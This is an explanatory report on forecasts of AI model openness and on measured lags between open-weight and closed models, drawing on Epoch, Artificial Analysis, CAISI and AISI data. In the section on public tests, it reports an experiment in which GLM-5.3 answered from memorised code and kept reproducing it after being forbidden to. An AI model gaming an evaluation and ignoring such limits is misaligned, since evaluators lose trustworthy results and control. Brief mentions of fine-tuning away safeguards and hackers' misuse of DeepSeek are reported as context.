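# Forecasts of AI model openness, 2019 to 2026, and how they turned out

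## What model openness means and how forecasts about it can be checked

Model openness is the degree to which people outside an AI developer can obtain, run, study and change its models. Since 2019, researchers, scenario writers, prediction platforms and the developers themselves have forecast whether developers would keep publishing their models, whether companies or governments would end the practice, and how far public models would trail the best private ones.

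### Weights, training and the frontier

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest models have more than a trillion weights. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

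Training a model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. They can also train it further or remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheaper way to get some of the same ability. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself raise the highest level of capability, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. It can speed up diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. Diffusion also happens through copying, independent work, deliberate release or leaks, such as the leak of Meta's first Llama model in 2023.

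Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. If the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them, so some evaluators run private tests, whose questions they never publish. A single benchmark covers a narrow skill, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a version of the ECI that combines 39 benchmarks. The frontier is the best capability that any released model had shown by a given date.

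Two numbers describe the distance between open and closed models. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level and an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, reaching it too. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates both using another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, which is the lag. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the capability gap was 31 points.

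Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same Kimi model, counting back from 3 December instead of from the release. That count grows by one every day until a better open model comes out. Either number could appear in a headline as "the lag". Both compare only released models, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. A forecast about the gap between released and unreleased models is harder to check.

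### From fully closed to fully open

Openness comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of releases into six levels of access, beginning with systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Her examples of these include Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described publicly but did not release.

In ordinary use, a "closed model" is any model that people can reach only through its developer's product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that the procedure between the input text and the output text is hidden and may involve several models and filters. A closed model's benchmark score can therefore be the score of a whole system.

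Structured access is a deliberate version of this arrangement. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction that prevents the user from doing harm with the system and from getting round the controls by modifying or rebuilding it. An early example in the paper is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which approved users reached through a web page or an API. Anyone building an application on it needed OpenAI's consent. Shevlane thought withholding selected pieces of a model was a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers had tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT, publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model.

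Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions, while watching for misuse. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months. The term describes a process more than a final level of openness, since GPT-2 is now simply a downloadable model. A leak can also cut the process short. Stability AI began in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term differently, to mean release to progressively larger groups of people.

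An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known example. The download doesn't have to include the training data or training code, and the licence may carry restrictions, as Meta's Llama licences do.

Open source in the strict sense requires more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release data they cannot share. InfoQ (2024) reported the definition's approval. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that goes further, with every training stage, intermediate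 checkpoint and data point released. Partial cases are easy to find. DR Tulu, a research agent, was released with its weights, data and code, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not classify it as "fully open" because it was built on another developer's open-weight model, whose original training data is not fully available.

### Four claims that forecasts mix together

The claim "Open AI will fall behind" may contain up to four predictions, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

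The first is about the size of the lag. Estimates published since October 2025 range from around three months, in one of the studies listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, to about a year, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Supply depends on what developers choose to do. In the spring of 2026 Alibaba, until then a leading publisher of open weights, kept its top model proprietary for the first time. DeepSeek still released the weights of its V4 model in April, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai published the weights of theirs. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* took this pattern as a sign that Alibaba was following its own business strategy and not an instruction from Beijing. Supply can also come from new sources. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026) quotes an Amazon vice president who saw "a miss in the market" for an American open-weight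 model from a company of Amazon's reputation. Amazon then filled that gap with a model called Ergo.

Government permission can fall between full approval and a ban. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models, such as 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls could stop the release of the strongest Chinese open models, but the government also plans automatic licences for open-source release, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing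 law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The firm warns that companies cannot rely on these licences until the final rules appear. A forecast that "China will restrict open weights" could therefore reasonably be judged either right or wrong.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* describes an open letter from that July in which twenty-five companies, investors and foundations had argued against restrictions. In practice, any ban would affect future models, because other people already have copies of the old ones on their machines.

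Relevance is the claim that open models change what happens in the world, and it is the hardest of the four to test. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar non-Americans from its strongest models, and that users turned to open ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. But most of that period came before the order, and the article also mentions the rising cost of closed models, so the order can explain only part of the fall at best. It is also hard to tell how much openness contributes to harm. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used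 DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. To show that openness mattered there, one would need to know what the attackers could have done without it. Specialists call the difference openness makes to harm marginal risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to estimate.

An invented forecast shows why the claims need separate grades. Suppose somebody wrote in January 2025, "By December 2026 Alibaba will keep its best model closed, and the best model anyone can download will therefore be more than a year behind." The forecast is right about supply, at least for Alibaba, which released its latest Qwen flagship without weights, as Ding and Anderson report. It is badly wrong about lag, which Raschka puts at 93 days on 3 December. The forecaster assumed that one company's decision would determine what the public could download, but Moonshot AI published Kimi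 K3.1 Pro anyway. Grading the whole forecast "half right" would hide that faulty inference, which is the most useful part of the result. The forecast makes no prediction about permission or relevance, so it can't be graded on either.

### Rules for scoring

Anyone who grades an old forecast already knows the outcome and can easily let it influence how they interpret the text. A few rules guard against this.

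A forecast's wording is best graded as a careful reader of the time would have understood it. The phrase "open source" causes the most trouble. The Open Source Initiative had no approved definition for AI until 2024, and many writers used the phrase for any model with downloadable weights. Many still do. The Dawn article, for example, treats "open source" and "open weights" as the same thing. A 2022 forecast about "open-source models" is therefore about open weights, unless its author clearly meant data and code as well. Applying the 2024 definition would leave very little to grade. In August 2026, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the data recipe the definition requires.

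A verdict on how far open models lag should state the date and the measure, because "a year behind" can be true on one test and false on another in the same month. By Raschka's estimate, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model from any country was 93 days behind and the best American one was 177 days behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If a forecaster chose a measure, the forecast should be judged by it. Otherwise, a general index such as the ECI, read at the forecast's own date, is probably the fairest substitute, and the verdict should name it.

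A forecast's silence about open models is weak evidence about their relevance and almost no evidence about supply or permission. This is especially true of dated scenarios, which are narratives of the future that assign events to particular years. A scenario may leave out open models because its author expected them to disappear, but equally because the author expected them to survive without affecting the plot, or ran out of room.

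It helps to mark vague and conditional claims as such, because they can be hard to check. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a prediction that open-weight models will be banned "before too long". The prediction has no deadline, so it could go unfulfilled for years without being wrong. A conditional forecast can be precise and still go untested because its condition is never met. Developers' promises are often conditional. Many developers promise to add safeguards or withhold a model if it reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that even versions fine-tuned to remove their protections had stayed below its "high" thresholds. If that finding is correct, the release is consistent with a promise to withhold models above the threshold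 but doesn't test whether OpenAI would keep such a promise.

### Events from 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months | Solaiman |
| 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to approved users through an API | Shevlane |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion's weights leak 12 days after its hosted release | Solaiman |
| 2024 | The Open Source Initiative approves a definition of open-source AI | InfoQ |
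| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 with open weights | Transpacifica |
| July 2026 | Twenty-five companies and other bodies sign a letter against US restrictions | The News |
| 16 October 2026 | Two Chinese ministries propose export controls on advanced AI technologies | Akin |
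| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon releases Ergo with open weights | Khaleej Times |

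## How far open-weight models trail on general capability indexes

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The result depends on the index, how close two scores must be to count as a match, and which models are averaged. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their published estimates range from about two months to about a year.

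### A worked example

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its estimates. In its May 2026 table, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, whose weights came out on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.00. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

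The measured lag can differ when the count starts from a closed model. Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5's score of 150, 256 days (about eight and a half months) after GPT-5's release. But the frontier had reached K2.6's own score only five months before K2.6 came out. The two figures differ because the frontier stayed at 150 from August to November, so scores just above 150 were first reached three months later than 150 itself.

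The scores are also estimates. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28, released on 5 February 2026). A researcher who considered the two models statistically tied, and counted a tie as catching up, would put Kimi's lag at 74 days instead of 153.

### Epoch AI's three estimates

Epoch AI first estimated the gap in November 2024. It found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, TIME reported. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

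Single benchmarks from that period could make the gap look very large. In a comparison updated in February 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and by 29 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Phi-4 was then the best downloadable model on both tests. These score differences cover only two narrow skills, and converting them into months requires knowing when earlier closed models reached Phi-4's level.

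The second estimate, from October 2025, used the ECI and covered January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI plotted the best closed and open scores over time, then averaged how much later open models reached each score. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. For example, Epoch treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

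Those intervals are wide partly because the gap kept changing. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch also warned that the gap in late 2025 probably looked larger than it was, because newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still had too few test results for a score. The warning was sound, but gpt-oss-120b was a poor example. In the May 2026 table, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 is more than three points above DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, while gpt-oss-120b is slightly below it.

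For its third estimate, Epoch calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To test for significance, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, since a closed model can come out ahead in 94% of samples and still count as matched.

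Open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or six if the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this as a slight widening since October 2025. The evidence for that is weak, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the new window covers only five months, compared with almost three years for the old one. The two methods also measure the lag from different starting points. Epoch's 14 months for DeepSeek-V2 began when GPT-4 came out. Under the 2026 method, the lag would begin on the last day when DeepSeek-V2's score would still have matched the frontier. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, so the same catch-up would take about two months or less by this measure. But the 2026 method also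 adds a day to the lag for every day that passes without a better open model, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Epoch says the four-month estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models do not always release their strongest ones. The table also lacks ECI scores for some open models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026, inside the study window.

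All three estimates concern the best open models, which are usually too large for a home computer. An August 2025 study listed by Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Why a year became three months

The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it includes most of the period in which Epoch had earlier found a lag of about a year. If the lag had been a year at every level until late 2024, the longer average could hardly have been as low as 3.5 months. The difference between the first two estimates therefore doesn't show that open models closed three quarters of the gap in eleven months.

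Llama 3.1 405B's lag depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It trailed GPT-4 by 16 months, but its score in the October 2025 table (128.05) is almost the same as that of GPT-4o (128.42), which had come out ten weeks earlier. If ties count, it also matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about a month old. The 2024 headline example used the GPT-4 comparison, while the 2025 average includes the shorter lags.

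The table below uses the same method for three closed models that each led the index for at least three months, so any change in the lag is not due to a change in method. An open model counts as matching a closed one only if its published Epoch score is at least as high.

| Closed model | ECI | Release | First open model to reach that score | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
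| o1 | 143 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 150 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8½ months |

By this measure, the lag fell by about half after GPT-4 and then stopped falling. Three cases are not many, and models that lead for a long time give longer lags than average. GPT-4 is also an unusual starting point because no model overtook it for about a year, so much of the 16 months reflects OpenAI's lead over all other developers, including closed ones. Still, the comparison suggests that the lag really halved, and that the rest of the drop from a year to three months came from the change of method.

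Interconnects, a researcher's newsletter that strongly supports open models, reached a similar view in early 2026. It said the gap was holding steady at about six months, although every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that it is about to close.

### Four months and eight points

The May 2026 study found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months and by 8 ECI points. These two figures don't fit Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, it would gain about 5 points in four months and take more than six months to gain 8.

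On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines for closed and open models, and the gap is the vertical distance. If both lines were straight and parallel, one could convert either distance into the other. But models are released one at a time, so the real lines rise in steps.

The lag in days and the gap in points can change by different amounts. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 153.4 instead of 151.6, the gap would have been almost two points smaller, but the lag would still have been 153 days because Gemini 3 Pro would still have been the first closed model above it. A new closed model can widen the gap with little effect on the lag. On 20 April 2026, the best closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap rose to 7.8 points, while Kimi's lag had grown by three days.

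The rule about ties explains more of the mismatch than the steps do. It shortens the lag because an open model gets credit for matching closed models that scored somewhat higher, but it doesn't affect the gap, which Epoch calculates by subtracting one score from the other. Without the rule, the lag is six months. At 15 points a year, that equals 7.5 points, very close to the 8 that Epoch measured.

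Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, so a reader who uses their release dates to convert points to time will get a lag twice as long as the headline figure. Other companies were sometimes ahead of OpenAI during that period, and the frontier as a whole moved faster than OpenAI's models did.

### The Artificial Analysis series

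Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a combined score called the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a copy of the index from 17 June 2026 to calculate a lag for every open model that had beaten all earlier open models. Only 23 of the 324 models qualified. The method is the simple one used for Kimi K2.6, with no allowance for ties.

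The gap narrows much more clearly in this series than in Epoch's scores. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. The low was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lag was 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model when the data was copied.

The peak is somewhat doubtful because the lag for DeepSeek V3, the model from which the fall begins, differs by more than six months between the two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 was only about as good as Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. On the ECI, it scored more than five points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to reach its level was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which gives a lag of three and a half months. One possible reason for the difference is that the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis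 index consists of tests that are difficult for today's models. As yaroslavvb notes, older models score low on it, and their order at the very bottom is unreliable.

The record low is sensitive in the same way. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was then 2.2 months old. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Sonnet 4.6's level in November 2025. If V4 Pro also matched Sonnet 4.6 on the ECI, its lag there would be about five months. The extra three months would come entirely from the two indexes ranking two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.6, in opposite orders.

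The lag also varies across the components of the index. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* gets the date in its title by extending one falling trend line to zero. It then repeats the calculation for 18 Artificial Analysis measures and finds that the average lag is almost completely flat, at just under five months. The coding index is the exception, with a lag that fell from 15 months to one or two. Someone who mainly used AI to write software would have had good reason to think that open models were catching up fast, even though people with broader needs might have noticed little change.

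### Measuring by era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history. A test that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 is now so easy that every leading model does well on it, so the analysis divides the history into three eras and uses different tests for each.

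- Early scaling ran from 2022 to 2024. The tests were school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge.
- The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. Its tests include competition mathematics and very specialised academic questions.
- The agentic era began in 2025, when models started to carry out long tasks with tools. Its tests cover software engineering, web research and work in a computer terminal.

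Within each era, the best result on a test counts as 100, and a model's score is its simple average across the tests. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open model Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed that 35.8-point gap in July 2024. The second era began with a 12.1-point gap between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. The May 2025 update to R1 closed it, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. In the third era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

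The near-halving of the lag, from 8.5 months to 4.8, depends heavily on the choice of Opus 4.5 to open the third era. A fall to six months would be a drop of less than a third. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, though GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, marginally below the level GPT-5 had reached more than three months earlier. Kimi K2.6 passed both models on the same day, so the catch-up timed from GPT-5 took about as long as in the second era.

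The method measures only how quickly open developers reproduce a new technique after someone else has shown that it works, which is narrower than the title suggests. Closed developers keep releasing models in the meantime. By the time the R1 update caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average interval between major closed releases also shrank, from 213 days in the first era to 51 in the third, so an open model that catches up with the first model of an era now has more successors left to match.

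Cloutier and colleagues raise two objections to their own result. They admit that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They also consider whether open models only seem to catch up faster because closed developers now spend longer on safety testing before release. They reject this explanation because GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 was released about 114 days after they assume its training ended.

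### Levels that open models have not reached

A lag can be calculated only for a score that an open model has already reached. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 in June 2026 with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is for reaching 51, and yaroslavvb warns against reading it as the distance to the frontier. Open models might take three months or a year to reach 60.

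*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since closed models were as capable as today's open models, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time until open models are as capable as today's closed models. The two are equal only if the lag stays constant, and forecasters are usually trying to predict whether it will.

A backward-looking estimate of the lag can badly understate how long open models will take to match the next closed model. In August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the closed frontier on Epoch's index, so such an estimate would have been close to zero. OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and by Cloutier and colleagues' count, open models took eight and a half months to reach its level.

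Average catch-up times have a related problem, because slow catch-ups are missing from the data until they finish. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives an example from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where no open model had matched o1's advance after eleven months. An average of completed catch-ups on WeirdML would have left out o1, making open models' lag look shorter.

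Picking the best open model by its score also introduces a winner's curse. Benchmark scores are partly luck, and the highest of several hundred probably benefited from more luck than most. This makes the leading open model look closer to the closed leaders than it is. Luck also raises the closed leaders' scores, which makes the gap look wider, so the net effect is uncertain.

There are few general estimates for the last months of 2026. Epoch AI's list of studies up to the end of October has no estimate on the general index after May, although it includes a lag of about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The most recent general figures are Raschka's for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of these, the count of 93 days on 3 December is more comparable to Epoch's four months, because both include the days spent waiting for the next open model. That count, too, is for a level that open models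 had already matched, and on the same date none had reached the score of Claude Fable 5.2.

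## The lag on private tests and cyber tasks

Open-weight models usually look closer to the frontier on published tests than on unpublished ones. For example, DeepSeek's own benchmark results put DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, level with closed models that were about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a different set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind.

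### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI (2026) committed to its nine benchmarks before it had any results, so it could not pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Nobody outside CAISI has the questions for PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, is semi-private, which means a few third parties may have seen the questions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

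| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

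Whether a test is private explains only part of this pattern. All three models score so close to full marks in mathematics that the test can show little difference between them. The hacking test is public, yet DeepSeek does as badly on it as on the private tests, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. Difficult tests seem to reveal the gap whether they are public or private.

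To turn the scores into a lag, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The closed model that performed most like DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, from August 2025.

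Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI had already found in 2025 that Chinese open models trailed the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported this for DeepSeek's earlier models, and CAISI reached the same conclusion about Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November.

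### Why public tests may flatter open models

Developers can fit a model to a known test without cheating, by training it on similar tasks or failing to remove the test questions from its training data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that public benchmarks are easy to overfit and that leading American laboratories have a better sense of which abilities matter. He mentions complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to benchmarks, though he allows that faults in Alibaba's service may explain some of the model's odd behaviour.

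Narrow optimisation has a similar effect. Nearly three quarters of SWE-Bench comes from Django, a web-development framework, so a model that is very good at Django can score well without being equally good at other software. Open developers also have a strong incentive to do well on popular tests. Lambert observes that only the most successful open models find many users, and that open models compete mainly on current benchmarks.

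Memorised code can distort results even on a test that the evaluators built themselves. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model's answer drew on code it had reconstructed from memory. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. Memorisation shortens the measured lag only if open models gain more from it than closed models do, and this experiment did not compare the gains.

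Distillation could also keep the lag small. An open developer can start copying a closed model as soon as it is on sale, without discovering how to build it. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the claim without comment from Z.ai, and it remains unproven. GPT-5.5 had been out for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 appeared, so Z.ai would have had to work fast.

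Lambert thinks distillation explains much of the catch-up but is becoming less important. More of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and training on a teacher model's answers is a poor substitute for that.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's large gap on hacking tests. Distillation could explain both this gap and a small one on other tasks. If a closed model's safeguards block hacking requests, a developer copying the model can collect many of its answers about mathematics but few about attacks. But because distillation can be used to explain either a small gap or a large one, both claims need direct evidence, and neither has much.

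### Testing errors that count against open models

An evaluator who wants to keep test questions secret may not want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, and so may rent the open model from another company that promises to keep no data. Such hosts sometimes run a model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores. These faults would make the lag look longer, especially on private tests.

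CAISI avoided the problem by running the models on servers it controlled, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. Faulty hosting therefore probably doesn't explain the eight-month lag. Small settings can still affect scores, though. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower.

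### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The researchers who distinguished the backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one also made the broadest comparison of public and private tests. Their 2026 study on the forum LessWrong used nine public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench, and eight private ones:

- FrontierMath and its hardest tier, Tier 4
- ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2
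- SimpleBench, a reasoning test
- WeirdML
- FictionLiveBench, which tests the handling of long texts
- METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete

For most benchmarks, the study set a threshold at every five percentage points. It measured the lag at each threshold as the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such measurements.

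Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, so the public tests understated the lag by almost half. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and then grew. There is some reason to believe this trend because two separate sets of tests show it, though Epoch's general index shows the lag levelling off over roughly the same period.

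The researchers acknowledged several weaknesses. Developers had reported many of the older scores themselves. Few benchmarks include every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether the first model recorded as crossing each threshold was plausibly the real first. The researchers overruled it only to include more measurements. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC tests had passed through developers' programming interfaces. Both kinds of exposure would favour closed models and lengthen the measured lag.

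The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject. All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category are private, and that category had the longest lag. Open models may be weaker at reasoning through unfamiliar problems, so secrecy may explain only part of the twofold difference in lag between the two groups of tests.

On WeirdML, one of the private tests, a model writes programs for 19 tasks and is scored on the best of five tries at each. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Llama 3.1 405B needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on this test. Open models including DeepSeek-R1, its May 2025 update, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 still trailed o1 after eleven months, but on Epoch's general index a version of Qwen3 had passed o1 in July 2025. WeirdML is one of the eight private benchmarks in the larger study and the same people run it, so its results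 are not independent support for that study.

### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models on hacking skills in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to ones that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives that lag as 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

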